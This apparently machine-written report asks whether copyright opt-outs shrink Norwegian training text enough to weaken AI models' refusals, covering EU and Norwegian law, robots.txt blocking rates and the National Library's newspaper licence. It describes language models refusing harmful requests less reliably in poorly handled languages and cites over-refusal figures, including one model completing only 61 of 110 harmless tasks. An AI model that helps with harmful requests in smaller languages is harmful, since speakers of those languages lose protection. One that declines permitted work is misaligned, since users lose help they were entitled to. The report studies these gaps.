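# Do opt-outs from AI training weaken safety behaviour in small languages?

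## The question and the background it needs

Authors, publishers and other rightsholders can refuse to let developers train AI models on their text, which is called an opt-out, or in legal language a reservation. An opt-out in English removes little of the enormous supply of English text, but a small language has far less text, and a few newspaper groups and book publishers may hold much of its edited prose. Opt-outs could therefore make models worse at the language, and models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages they handle poorly. No published study appears to have tested this whole sequence, from opt-outs to less reliable refusals.

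Suppose a Norwegian newspaper publisher withdraws its archive from the text on which the National Library of Norway trains language models. Kopinor, which licenses copying for Norwegian authors and publishers, has a contract with the library that lets rightsholders exclude their works from all future training (*Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, 2026). The contract may not last. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) protests that the government is bringing the whole project to an abrupt stop. A year after the withdrawal, someone asks a new model in Norwegian how to build a weapon at home, and the model explains how, though it refuses the same request in English. Did the missing archive contribute to the Norwegian answer?

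A rightsholder could realistically withdraw text in a small language. In Finland, one ended the licence for the full text of the Finnish News Agency's archive, which researchers had used through a national service for language data. The Language Bank of Finland's *Finnish News Agency Archive (1992-)* (2024) gave users three months' notice, and in a second notice (2025) the Language Bank told them to remove the text from their devices. Neither notice mentions AI as the reason, and versions that show only short contexts stayed available.

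Opt-outs usually come from individual rightsholders. In Norway, authors, publishers and media companies typically hold the rights to recent books and newspapers, according to *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, by Brygfjeld of the National Library. These owners make different choices. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, allows search engines but forbids AI training in its *robots.txt*, the file that sets terms for automated visitors. Schibsted, by contrast, agreed to let OpenAI bring articles from its newspapers VG and Aftenposten into ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI And Norwegian Media Group Cut A Content Deal*. One owner's choice can cover a lot of text. Amedia, a Norwegian group, has 107 newspapers, though there is no sign that it has opted out.

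Rightsholders sometimes act together. The Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) describes how a written request on behalf of Danish media companies led Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, to stop copying their sites. The decision there was still made by the owners of the text. It is much rarer for the speakers of a language to decide jointly whether models may learn it.

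### How models learn a language and how they learn to refuse

Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, is where a model learns grammar, vocabulary and most of its factual knowledge. Developers working on small languages often take an existing model and train it the same way on new text, usually in one language. This is called continued pretraining.

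Most newspaper and book text enters at this point. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes models that a research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built largely in this way, from open models by Mistral and Meta. The centre's latest training collection holds 88.45 billion tokens, of which media partners, including Schibsted and the public broadcaster NRK, supplied 5.76 billion (about 6.5%).

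Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a much smaller set of example requests and answers. For the NorwAI models, 53 students produced nearly 5,000 examples in three weeks, most of them questions and answers about Norwegian culture. Continued pretraining of NorwAI's biggest model took about 31,100 hours of processor time, and fine-tuning took 171.

Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. A developer can fine-tune a model thoroughly without it. For example, NorwAI taught its models to follow instructions and write better news summaries, but Gulla and colleagues warn that they have not specifically aligned any of the models against toxic or offensive output.

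The National Library of Norway (2026) added a safety step to Borealis, a family of Norwegian models built on Google's Gemma 3. Its developers wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, and trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. They then blended the result with the ordinary fine-tuned model, with a small loss in performance. The safety step used no newspaper text. The first Borealis release, in May 2026, used licensed newspaper text only for some 10,000 fine-tuning exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reported that models whose pretraining data included newspaper text followed in August.

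Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning gives a sense of how much refusal depends on the later stages of training. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) tested the same harmful prompts in five languages on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and on the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For prompts about cybercrime, the share of safe answers changed as follows.

| Language | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
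|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 95% |
| Spanish | 35% | 92% |
| French | 50% | 89% |
| German | 41% | 81% |
| Italian | 48% | 75% |

After pretraining alone, the model answered unsafely about half the time or more in every language. Fine-tuning improved safety most in English, by 66 percentage points, compared with 28 in Italian. The comparison cannot separate the effect of safety examples from that of the rest of the fine-tuning, and it covers one small model from 2024. Still, the result is what one would expect, since a newspaper archive contains court reports, football results and editorials but hardly any exchanges in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. If withholding the archive makes a model refuse less, the effect must be indirect, through the model's command of the language.

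### What a refusal rate measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model can achieve a high rate by declining nearly everything, so researchers also look for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. They often test jailbreaks too, which are requests worded to get an answer that the model's safety training should have prevented, for instance by presenting the dangerous part as fiction.

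Safety is harder to measure in small languages because a model that barely understands a question may give a muddled and therefore harmless answer, which a careless test will count as safe behaviour. This may be why the untuned Qwen model looked safer in Italian than in English. *RedVox* (2026), a study of models that take spoken requests, addresses this problem by grading whether the answer helps with the harmful request separately from whether the model understood the request at all.

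*Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks with software tools. It pairs each of 11 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same kind, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. In the paired tests, neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out any harmful requests, but Gemini completed all 110 of the harmless ones and Haiku only 61. If the test had used only harmful requests, the two models would have scored the same. Any claim that a model is safe or unsafe in Norwegian needs a similar check, because opt-outs could in principle reduce a model's understanding of Norwegian but leave the number of harmful answers unchanged, or even lower it.

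### Norwegian as a small language

About five million people speak Norwegian. Gulla and colleagues call it a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text available for training. The label is relative, since Norwegian has far more text than Somali or Northern Sámi but far less than English or German.

It also has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and far more text is available in Bokmål. The National Library of Norway's *Norwegian Newspaper Corpus*, which covers news sites from 1998 to 2019, has about 1.68 billion words of Bokmål and 68 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of roughly 25 to 1. The Sámi languages, which belong to a different language family, have even less text. In the Norwegian part of NorwAI's latest collection, Nynorsk makes up 5.2% and Sámi 0.155%. Brygfjeld judges that some of the Sámi languages don't have enough digital text to train a model at all. Losing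 an amount of text that would make little difference to Bokmål might therefore matter a good deal for Nynorsk, and most of all for Sámi.

Cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to another, helps offset such shortages. A model that learned to summarise from English examples can often summarise in Norwegian. Refusal also transfers to some extent, which is how a change in Norwegian text could affect a behaviour that developers taught mostly in English.

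### The proposed chain

The argument that opt-outs weaken refusals needs four claims to be true together:

1. Opt-outs make the collection of training text in the language noticeably smaller or poorer.
2. A model trained on the reduced collection has a weaker command of the language.
3. With a weaker command, refusals learned in English carry over less reliably.
4. No safety training in the language itself makes up for the loss.

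Opt-outs might not shrink the training collection much, because developers may ignore them, already hold copies, or find other text. Norwegian state institutions, for example, publish a lot of text that newspaper opt-outs don't affect. The National Library of Norway's *Målfrid 2026* gathers about 2.6 billion tokens of it from 720 public-sector domains, including some in three Sámi languages. But a large publisher's archive can be bigger. *Reading the News* (2026) drew on Bonnier News's Swedish newspapers and magazines and was left with 14.6 million articles and 8.5 billion tokens after removing duplicates and poor-quality text. Official documents are also a poor substitute for a newspaper's range of subjects and styles.

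A smaller collection of text does not necessarily produce a noticeably weaker model. Copyright-protected text does seem to help. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* summarises a national experiment in which models trained on Norwegian books and newspapers performed better than models trained without them. But the remaining text may be good enough for most purposes, and closely related languages can fill some of the gap, as when NorwAI deliberately added Danish and Swedish.

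The claim about transfer is the hardest to assess because it is a matter of degree. Models may well refuse less in languages they handle poorly, but it may also be true that losing some newspapers does not reduce a model's Norwegian to nearly that level. A model with slightly stiff Norwegian and patchy coverage of recent slang and local politics can still recognise a request for a bomb recipe. Model size also matters. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) gave safe answers to 98 or 99% of the cybercrime prompts in all five languages, nearly eliminating the gap between English and Italian. All five are large languages, so the result provides little evidence about Nynorsk or Sámi. To support the chain, a study would have to show that models refuse less often as their language ability declines within the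 range that opt-outs can affect.

Finally, developers can teach refusal in the language directly. If that works, a loss earlier in the chain may never affect the user. In Norway, the National Library gave Borealis a safety step, while NorwAI released its models without a specific one.

### Two meanings of safety

Researchers who test models in Norwegian use the word "safety" in two senses. One is the refusal of harmful requests, which is what *TryggLLM* (2026), the first safety benchmark for Norwegian, tests. To build it, native speakers translated two English sets of test prompts by hand and adapted them to Norwegian conditions, writing in Bokmål or Nynorsk as they preferred.

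The other is whether a model gives correct and careful answers about local health care, law and public services. A chatbot fails in this sense if it misstates a patient's rights or describes another country's emergency services to someone in Bergen, even if nobody asked it for anything harmful. *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares five models on 36 scenarios of Norwegian public and social life. Simula's researchers later worked with the Directorate of Health on a way to compare models where no ready-made test exists, described in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026). Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* reports that when they tried this method on Borealis and Gemma 3, which model was safer depended on the task.

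Opt-outs could affect local knowledge and refusals differently. Newspapers and books are full of information about Norwegian hospitals, courts and benefits, so withholding them might directly worsen answers about Norway, even if nothing carries over from English. An effect on refusals requires the whole chain, so evidence of one effect is weak evidence of the other. Models can also improve on local tasks while still having safety problems. Simula found that Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher than the models they were built from on Norwegian health-care tasks, but safety under sustained pressure remained a major challenge.

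## How text is withheld from AI training, and how much goes missing

Opt-outs in Europe rest on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. The directive defines mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and trends (quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). For text on the web, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The law firm Hannes Snellman's guide, *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples.

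The directive is older than today's chatbots, and Kopinor's *Høringsuttalelse* points out that it mentions neither AI nor machine learning as an example of mining. In November 2026, Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded in a Hungarian web publisher's case against Google that the exception generally does cover the training of language models. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) stresses that his opinion does not bind the judges, who may not decide the question at all. Szpunar advised them to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on this publisher's articles.

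Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including reservations made under the directive. But *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, by the law firm Revera, observes that most content carries no reservation in the required format, so in practice training on it is presumed lawful.

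The required format for an opt-out is also unclear. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, court rulings in Hamburg and Amsterdam reflect two incompatible readings, one treating a reservation of rights as a declaration to people and the other as a signal to machines. A small publisher that writes "no AI training" in Norwegian at the foot of its website therefore can't be sure it has opted out.

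### Norwegian law in 2026

Norway is not in the EU but adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area. It has been slow with this directive, and the government proposed the necessary changes to the Copyright Act only on 27 March 2026, in Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Endringer i åndsverkloven mv* (2026). A new section 50 e would let anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has forbidden it. In June the bill was before the family and culture committee of the Storting, Norway's parliament, and no vote appears to have followed.

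Norwegian law currently has no general exception for text and data mining, so a developer who copies protected text in Norway would normally need permission. Under the bill, publishers would have to object in advance instead of waiting for a developer to ask them.

A second new rule, section 50 f, may matter more for Norwegian models. It would let research and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access, and keep the copies, for text and data mining in research. Under the directive, rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception, and the bill would stop them from restricting it by contract. Norway's best-known model builders are a national library and a university centre. If training a model for public release counts as research, some opt-outs would not affect them.

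Norwegian music organisations have criticised the bill from the rightsholders' side. In *Innspill til Stortingets familie- og kulturkomité* (2026), the songwriters' association NOPA calls the right of reservation purely illusory because its members cannot enforce it. TONO, which collects music royalties, argues in *Input to the Bill on Amendments to the Intellectual Property Act* (2026) that the opt-out model does not work. The artists' union Creo (2026) wants the Storting to postpone the mining rules until the EU has evaluated the directive, and the composers' association Norsk Komponistforening (2026) warns that Norway could adopt the rules just as the EU revises them. The European Parliament has already voted for new rules on AI and copyright, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). Storting members Høyer-Berntsen and Fiskaa have proposed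 stronger protection against training without consent in *Representantforslag 249 S*.

The opposite worry is that refusals work too well. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data* that countries with restrictive rules lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Meta funded the research, though Biga still regards the EU's opt-out as a balanced compromise. Biga and NOPA can hardly both be right about the same rule, because illusory reservations would keep very little of the language's text out of training.

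### Crawler instructions and contracts

Most opt-outs on the open web are a few lines in a robots.txt file. The owner puts the file at the root of the website and lists which crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) may not fetch which pages. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips the pages it may not fetch. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would support this system (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*).

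Large developers run different crawlers for different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, while its OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for search and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when someone asks a question. A newspaper can therefore block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Blocking CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl's archive, has wider effects because many developers train on that archive.

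Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a company trains on its users' conversations, text from a site that blocked GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User could still reach its training data. Other opt-out signals exist, but few sites use them. A "noai" tag in the page itself appeared on less than 0.2% of the sites they analysed. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, recommends thirteen opt-out techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which suggests how unsettled the practice is.

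Contracts and paywalls work differently from robots.txt, because the developer may need the publisher to hand over the text. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent*, a consultancy's analysis, lists paywalls, terms of service and licences among the controls that publishers can use alongside robots.txt. Kopinor's *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026) explains that publishers in Norway can exempt publications and single articles from the national newspaper agreement. If an archive was never on the open web, such an exemption can withhold nearly all of its text, because there is no public page for a crawler to copy.

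### How much of the web is restricted

The number of websites that block AI crawlers varies widely with the kind of site. Three studies counted the sites that block GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and separately examined 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating service had assessed. FT Strategies looked at 70 large publishers, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) covered 569 startup websites.

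| Sites | Share blocking GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Startups (569) | 2% | *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* |
| Million most visited sites | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited sites | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| News outlets (3,668) | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Large publishers (70) | 56% | FT Strategies |

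The websites most likely to opt out are the ones whose writing developers would most want. Only 3.7% of outlets rated low for factual reporting blocked GPTBot. The gap between reputable and unreliable outlets has also widened. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

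However, blocked websites vary widely in size, so counting them does not measure how much text is lost. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational English web text, and deleted everything from sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the collection's tokens. To simulate an opt-out by the whole news industry, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took away only about another 4%. The mix of subjects barely changed, apart from a smaller share of news and science and a larger share of personal blogs.

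Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a much higher figure for the same collection. Over 20% of its tokens gathered before 2024 came from pages whose domains barred Common Crawl from them by August 2025. Their check came seven months later, and they sampled only pages from the million most visited sites, where blocking may be more common than on the rest of the web. They found no decline in quality. The share of general English web text that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, although the share from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

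Figures by language are scarce. *Apertus* (2025) gives the best available, in describing how the Swiss developers of a multilingual model filtered their data. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed, took the top million in English and the top million in all other languages combined, and retrieved the robots.txt files that were still reachable. If a site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, they deleted its text from every year back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the tokens in English and about 4% of those in the other languages combined.

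The 4% figure is only weak evidence against the idea that opt-outs hit small languages hardest, because it is an average over more than 1,800 languages and the biggest of them dominate it. The method could also undercount losses in small languages, because a local newspaper with a modest archive may not make the top million, and the developers treated any site without an available file as free to use. The figure for Norwegian could be well above or well below 4%.

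Opt-outs affect text collections for smaller languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a multilingual web collection that excludes pages whose robots.txt files disallow the crawlers it relies on.

### What Nordic publishers do

No one seems to have published a count of how many Norwegian newspapers block AI crawlers. Only a handful of individual choices are known, and they differ. SVT's ban on training and the Danish publishers' joint request to Common Crawl, both described earlier, are clear refusals. The Norwegian publishers' association, MBL, complains in *Mediene må rustes i møtet med tek-gigantene* (2026) that global technology companies increasingly build their services on Norwegian media content, but this does not amount to an opt-out.

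Publishers are hard to sort into those that share text and those that refuse. Schibsted, for example, supplied text to NorwAI and signed a deal with OpenAI in 2025. The OpenAI deal does not by itself put Schibsted's archive into the next model's training data, because showing an article in one of ChatGPT's answers is a different use from pretraining. The deal also does not help developers who have no deal of their own.

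Larger publishers abroad have been similarly selective. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *Le Monde*, *Bild* and the *Washington Post*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other companies'. Text withheld this way is missing from only some models. In a small language, public and academic developers may be the most likely to go without it, because they cannot pay what OpenAI can.

### Why less goes missing than the opt-outs suggest

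An opt-out does not remove text from a model already trained on it. Older copies of the text also survive. Common Crawl follows the instructions a site has in force on the day of the crawl, so its archive still holds pages from sites that blocked it later. A developer who wants to respect today's opt-outs has to delete those pages, as the makers of Apertus did.

Copies of opted-out text also remain on other websites. Fan and colleagues searched a collection of documents for runs of 50 tokens that matched *New York Times* articles. Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of documents with such a match from 0.354% to 0.267%, a fall of only about a quarter. They read the remaining matches and found that many came from articles that other sites had republished.

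The facts in a text may spread even if no one copies its wording. In July 2026, the *Klassekampen* newspaper article *«Sagaen om Isfolket» er brukt til å trene KI* (Eggesbø, 2026) reported that researchers had found pirated Norwegian novels in an AI training set. The article is behind a paywall, but a news agency summarised it, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* carries that summary, including the main findings, free to read. A model that never sees the *Klassekampen* article could still learn what it reported, though it would learn less about *Klassekampen*'s style.

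The pirated novels are an example of text used without its owners' permission. Researchers at BI Norwegian Business School and Oslo Metropolitan University mapped the Scandinavian material in Books3, a collection of books that several developers, including Meta, have used for training. They found books by 27 Norwegian authors published in Norway. Margit Sandemo had the most titles from Scandinavian publishers, with 21 of the 47 volumes in her popular series *Sagaen om Isfolket*. Her publisher did not know the books were there and called their use a clear breach of copyright.

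An opt-out today would not affect models already trained on those volumes. But Books3 is a poor substitute for a lost newspaper archive. Terje Colbjørnsen, one of the researchers, describes the material as almost entirely fiction, with some general non-fiction and little academic writing. The books of twenty-seven authors also contain very little text compared with the billions of tokens in a national news collection.

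Finally, some developers may ignore opt-outs. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, as Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But Digi.no's *Medier* relays a Reuters report that several AI companies' crawlers ignore it. That claim came from TollBit, which brokers licences between publishers and AI developers and so gains if publishers feel unprotected. Both could be true, since large operators may comply while smaller ones do not.

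If so, opt-outs would mainly limit developers who take consent seriously. A national library that honours every refusal could end up with less Norwegian text than a foreign company that ignores them. The missing archive could then affect answers from some models but not others.

### Why the loss can still weigh more in a small language

The overall percentages don't show how concentrated the ownership of good text can be. Suppose a tenth of all available text in each of two hypothetical languages, one large and one small, is edited news and books. Thousands of publishers share that text in the large language, but three hold most of it in the small one. If the three largest publishers in each language opt out, the small language loses most of its edited text for training.

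| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| All available text | 5,000 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
| Edited news and books | 500 billion | 4 billion |
| Held by the three largest publishers | 5 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Loss as a share of all text | 0.1% | 6% |
| Loss as a share of edited text | 1% | 60% |

The small language loses fewer tokens but a far larger share of its edited prose. If a third of the withdrawn text survives in old crawls and republished copies, the small language's loss shrinks to 1.6 billion tokens, which is 4% of all its text and 40% of the edited part. An audit that reported only the 4% would make the loss look minor, and would not show whether the missing text was edited prose or shop listings.

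The real figures for Norwegian are less stark, at least in one collection. Media partners supplied 6.5% of NorwAI's latest training text, so if they all withdrew, the loss would be close to the 6% in the invented example. The Norwegian part would presumably lose a larger share, because the collection also contains other languages. However, the partners are unlikely to all leave at once.

Whether such a loss matters depends on how much edited text improves a model. Enstad, Farsethås and colleagues (2024) measured gains from Norwegian books and newspapers, which suggests that there is at least something to lose. The first claim in the chain therefore looks plausible for a language with few publishers but unproven for Norwegian. To settle it, someone would have to apply current opt-outs to a collection of Norwegian text and measure separately how much they remove from newspapers, books and other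 sources.

### When a community refuses

Copyright belongs to authors and publishers, not to the speakers of a language. Some indigenous peoples nonetheless claim a collective say over data in their language. They usually exercise it by keeping control of recordings and archives, because a community as such has no rights to reserve under Article 4.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known case. It gathered recordings from Māori speakers to build its own speech recognition. *Wired* reported in 2021 that Te Hiku had declined an offer from the American company Lionbridge to pay for Māori speech data. Its leaders explained that earlier generations were beaten for speaking Māori, and that outside companies now want to sell the language back to their descendants as a service.

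Te Hiku shares its data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, the principle that the broadcaster looks after the data without owning it and that any benefit should return to the people it came from. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, argues more broadly that Māori data is a *taonga*, a treasure, and should be under Māori governance. Removing names or paying individual speakers would not meet that demand, because neither gives Māori the authority to decide how the data is used.

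Sámi institutions have developed a similar idea, though mainly outside AI. The Sámi Parliament in Norway adopted guidelines for health research that call for collective consent on behalf of the Sámi people, in addition to each participant's consent. The guidelines concern health data and biological samples. No Sámi body is yet known to have refused AI training for a whole language.

A community's refusal could remove a larger share of a language's data than any newspaper's opt-out, because one archive may hold most of what exists. Te Hiku refused to give outside companies its data but trained its own models, so Māori still has language technology, and the community decides what those models learn to do.

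## National agreements that license text for training

Norway has tried to limit the loss from opt-outs by paying for text. On 19 December 2025 the National Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which acted for 23 organisations, including the news publishers' association MBL, the journalists' union and several writers' associations. For 45 million kroner in 2026 (roughly 4 million euros), the library may train language models on a licensed corpus of protected text. The parties cite the gains measured in the Mímir experiment to justify the deal.

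### What the library may use

The agreement covers only the text of newspapers, although many of the 23 organisations represent book authors, photographers or composers. It excludes pictures, audio, magazines, weeklies and the specialised press.

The parties intend the National Library of Norway to use only newspaper content that is more than one year old, as Kopinor explains on its website. Section 2 allows the library to use text "up to one year from the date of publication", which could be read as permission to use only fresh news. The Norwegian version from Kopinor (2026) has the same wording. The library counts back from the day it releases a model, so the cutoff moves forward with each release. Greger (2026) reported in November, in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, that the library can for now train on text up to and including 2024.

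The newest text is the most valuable, according to Greger's report. So even if nobody opts out, a model trained on licensed text lacks the past year's news. This gap probably affects refusals less than local knowledge, such as a change in sick pay that took effect last spring.

Kopinor can normally license only the works of rightsholders it represents. Norwegian law also allows extended collective licences, in which an agreement with a representative organisation can cover rightsholders the organisation does not represent. Norway already uses one for the Bookshelf, a service that lets people with a Norwegian IP address read digitised books published up to 2005. Section 3 of the newspaper agreement allows the same approach if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation. Text from rightsholders Kopinor does not represent would then be available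 for training unless they objected.

### What happens when publishers leave

Section 16 gives rightsholders two ways to remove text. They can exclude all their works, before or after the agreement takes effect, but the exclusion applies only to future training. They can also list individual articles, for example because of defamation or privacy. The library must check the list every three months and delete those articles from the corpus. Under section 24, models the library has already released stay available even if the whole agreement ends.

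In Section 19, which deals with the effect of many exclusions, the library made it a condition that the remaining text be representative in volume, language, genre and time period. If it stops being representative, the library can demand new terms, including a lower price, or end the agreement immediately.

A corpus can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a corpus has the same mix as the Norwegian Newspaper Corpus, in which Nynorsk makes up about 4% of the words. If every Nynorsk newspaper withdrew, the total volume would fall by only about 4%, but the library would have no licensed Nynorsk news. The agreement sets no minimum for any of the four, so the parties would have to negotiate how much loss is too much.

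A few large withdrawals could therefore lead the library to end the agreement because the corpus had become too thin, and it would then also lose the newspapers whose owners wanted to stay. Renegotiation seems more likely, since a library without a licence would have no newspapers to train new models on. Still, under section 19, some publishers' opt-outs could remove other publishers' text, which would strengthen the first link in the proposed chain.

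Section 19 addresses the library's concern about the quality of the corpus. The library has no matching right to reopen the agreement if models trained on the reduced corpus refuse fewer harmful requests, and no one is obliged to test for that when a publisher leaves. This is unsurprising in a copyright contract, but it means that even a large withdrawal would not automatically produce the evidence needed to tell whether opt-outs weaken safety.

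### Reasons for a publisher to stay

The money gives publishers a modest reason to stay. According to Greger, they first set aside sums for freelancers and the news agency NTB, then share the rest among the newspapers in the library's corpus. Half goes to the publishers and half to the journalists who write text, with equal shares for the journalists within each company. A journalist will typically get 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, but one at a small local paper may get close to 10,000.

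Aftenposten, one of the country's largest newspapers, gets about 450,000 kroner, or 1% of the annual total. That amount is unlikely to decide whether a company of its size takes part, but payment may matter more to a small paper.

The annual sum is fixed, so it does not fall automatically when a publisher leaves. The remaining newspapers could then each receive more, unless the library used section 19 to negotiate a lower price.

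Publishers that stay also get wider rights to use the models. The licence for the library's models forbids services that mainly replace access to the licensed newspapers, such as an app that summarises their articles so that readers don't need to open them. Section 7 of the agreement exempts participating publishers that have not opted out from this ban. A newspaper group that wants to build its own news assistant on a Norwegian model therefore has a commercial reason to leave its archive in the corpus.

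The number of publishers that have used section 16 does not seem to be public. Aftenposten and the small local paper Fjuken receive money, which suggests that at least some large and small newspapers have stayed.

### Who gains access

Under the agreement, almost anyone can use the finished models, but very few can train on the newspaper text.

| | Training on the newspaper text | Using the finished models |
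|---|---|---|
| National Library | Yes | Yes |
| Norwegian universities | For research, if the library allows it | Yes |
| Participating publishers | Their own text, with the library's help | Yes, including for news services |
| Other companies, Norwegian or foreign | Only with separate permission from rightsholders | Yes, except for services that mainly replace the licensed newspapers |

Under section 9, this agreement alone does not allow the library to pass the corpus to third parties. A company that wants the text must first get permission from the rightsholders, and the library will then help deliver it. The deal therefore gives no newspaper text to OpenAI, Google or the other developers of global models that many Norwegians use.

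For the same reason, an exclusion under section 16 does not reduce their training data. If someone asks ChatGPT in Norwegian how to build a weapon, a publisher's withdrawal from the library's corpus cannot make the answer worse, because OpenAI never had access to that corpus. What OpenAI has learned from Norwegian newspapers depends on its crawlers, its own licences and copies elsewhere on the web. The scenario that opened the report is therefore plausible only for a model built by the library or one of its research partners, or derived from such a model.

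A foreign developer could still benefit indirectly. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) lets anyone build new models from the library's models, free of charge and for commercial purposes. These include models trained on text that a library model generated, if the aim is to make the new model perform similarly. Google, for instance, could train a model on millions of Norwegian sentences generated by a Borealis model, but it would have to pass on the licence's restrictions to its own users. This might help a small model, but the largest commercial models would probably gain little from Borealis's Norwegian.

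Section 11 also limits the effect of opt-outs. The library often starts from a foreign base model, which another company has already trained, and the agreement does not regulate what text that company used. For example, Google may have collected a Norwegian newspaper's articles from the web before it released Gemma 3, on which the library built Borealis. If the newspaper later leaves the agreement, the library stops using its text, but anything Gemma learned from those articles remains in the next Norwegian model built on Gemma.

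The library's model may also inherit refusals from its base model. A developer like Google does most of its safety training before the library receives the model, and no Norwegian publisher can withdraw that training.

### Safety in the contract, the licence and the budget

None of the agreement's 24 sections requires the library to use safety data or run safety tests, but it is free to do both. Section 5 allows it to train models further to ensure quality and avoid bias, and the agreement's definition of training includes adapting models so that they "perform within desired parameters", which is broad enough to cover teaching a model to refuse. The parties must also meet regularly to discuss whether developments in AI call for changes to the agreement, so they could add a safety requirement without negotiating a new one.

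The model licence protects the owners of the training text. Section 4 has four conditions:

- Users must obey the law.
- They must not deliberately use a model to recreate its training data.
- They must not use the names of the library, authors or publishers to promote a product without permission.
- They must not offer services that mainly replace the licensed newspapers.

The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) confirms that the restrictions are meant to protect rightsholders. A user who breaks them gets a warning and can then lose the licence. Someone who asks a model for help with a crime may violate the first condition, but only because the act is already illegal.

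Other developers have used licences to forbid harmful uses in more detail. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, bans using it to harm children or to spread falsehoods intended to hurt others. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also prohibit a list of harmful uses, and according to the library's FAQ, users of a model built on another company's model must follow both licences. Borealis users must therefore follow Google's list, even though the Norwegian licence has none of its own. But a licence binds the people who use a model and does not make the model refuse anything, and terms of use are unlikely to deter someone who wants a bomb recipe.

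In *Statsbudsjettet 2026* (2026), the culture ministry (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet) gives the library 20 million kroner to train, update and release Norwegian and Sámi models, and 45 million for the newspaper agreement. Its instructions on language models set no safety target, and it reserves no money for safety testing. Some of the 20 million may still have paid for safety work, since the library added a safety step to Borealis.

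Safety examples can cost much less than newspaper text. As a rough guide, 53 NorwAI students wrote nearly 5,000 fine-tuning examples in three weeks. If they all worked full-time at 250 kroner an hour, their pay would come to about 1.5 million kroner, or 3% of the annual newspaper payment. Good safety examples would probably cost more because they need expert review and adaptation to Norwegian conditions, but even several times this amount would be much less than the newspaper payment.

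The library released its first models pretrained on newspapers in August 2026. The launch notice in Digi.no described Norway as leading the way towards safer and ethically grounded models, but included no test results. Payment and consent can make a model's origins more ethical, but they are not evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

### The missing money for books

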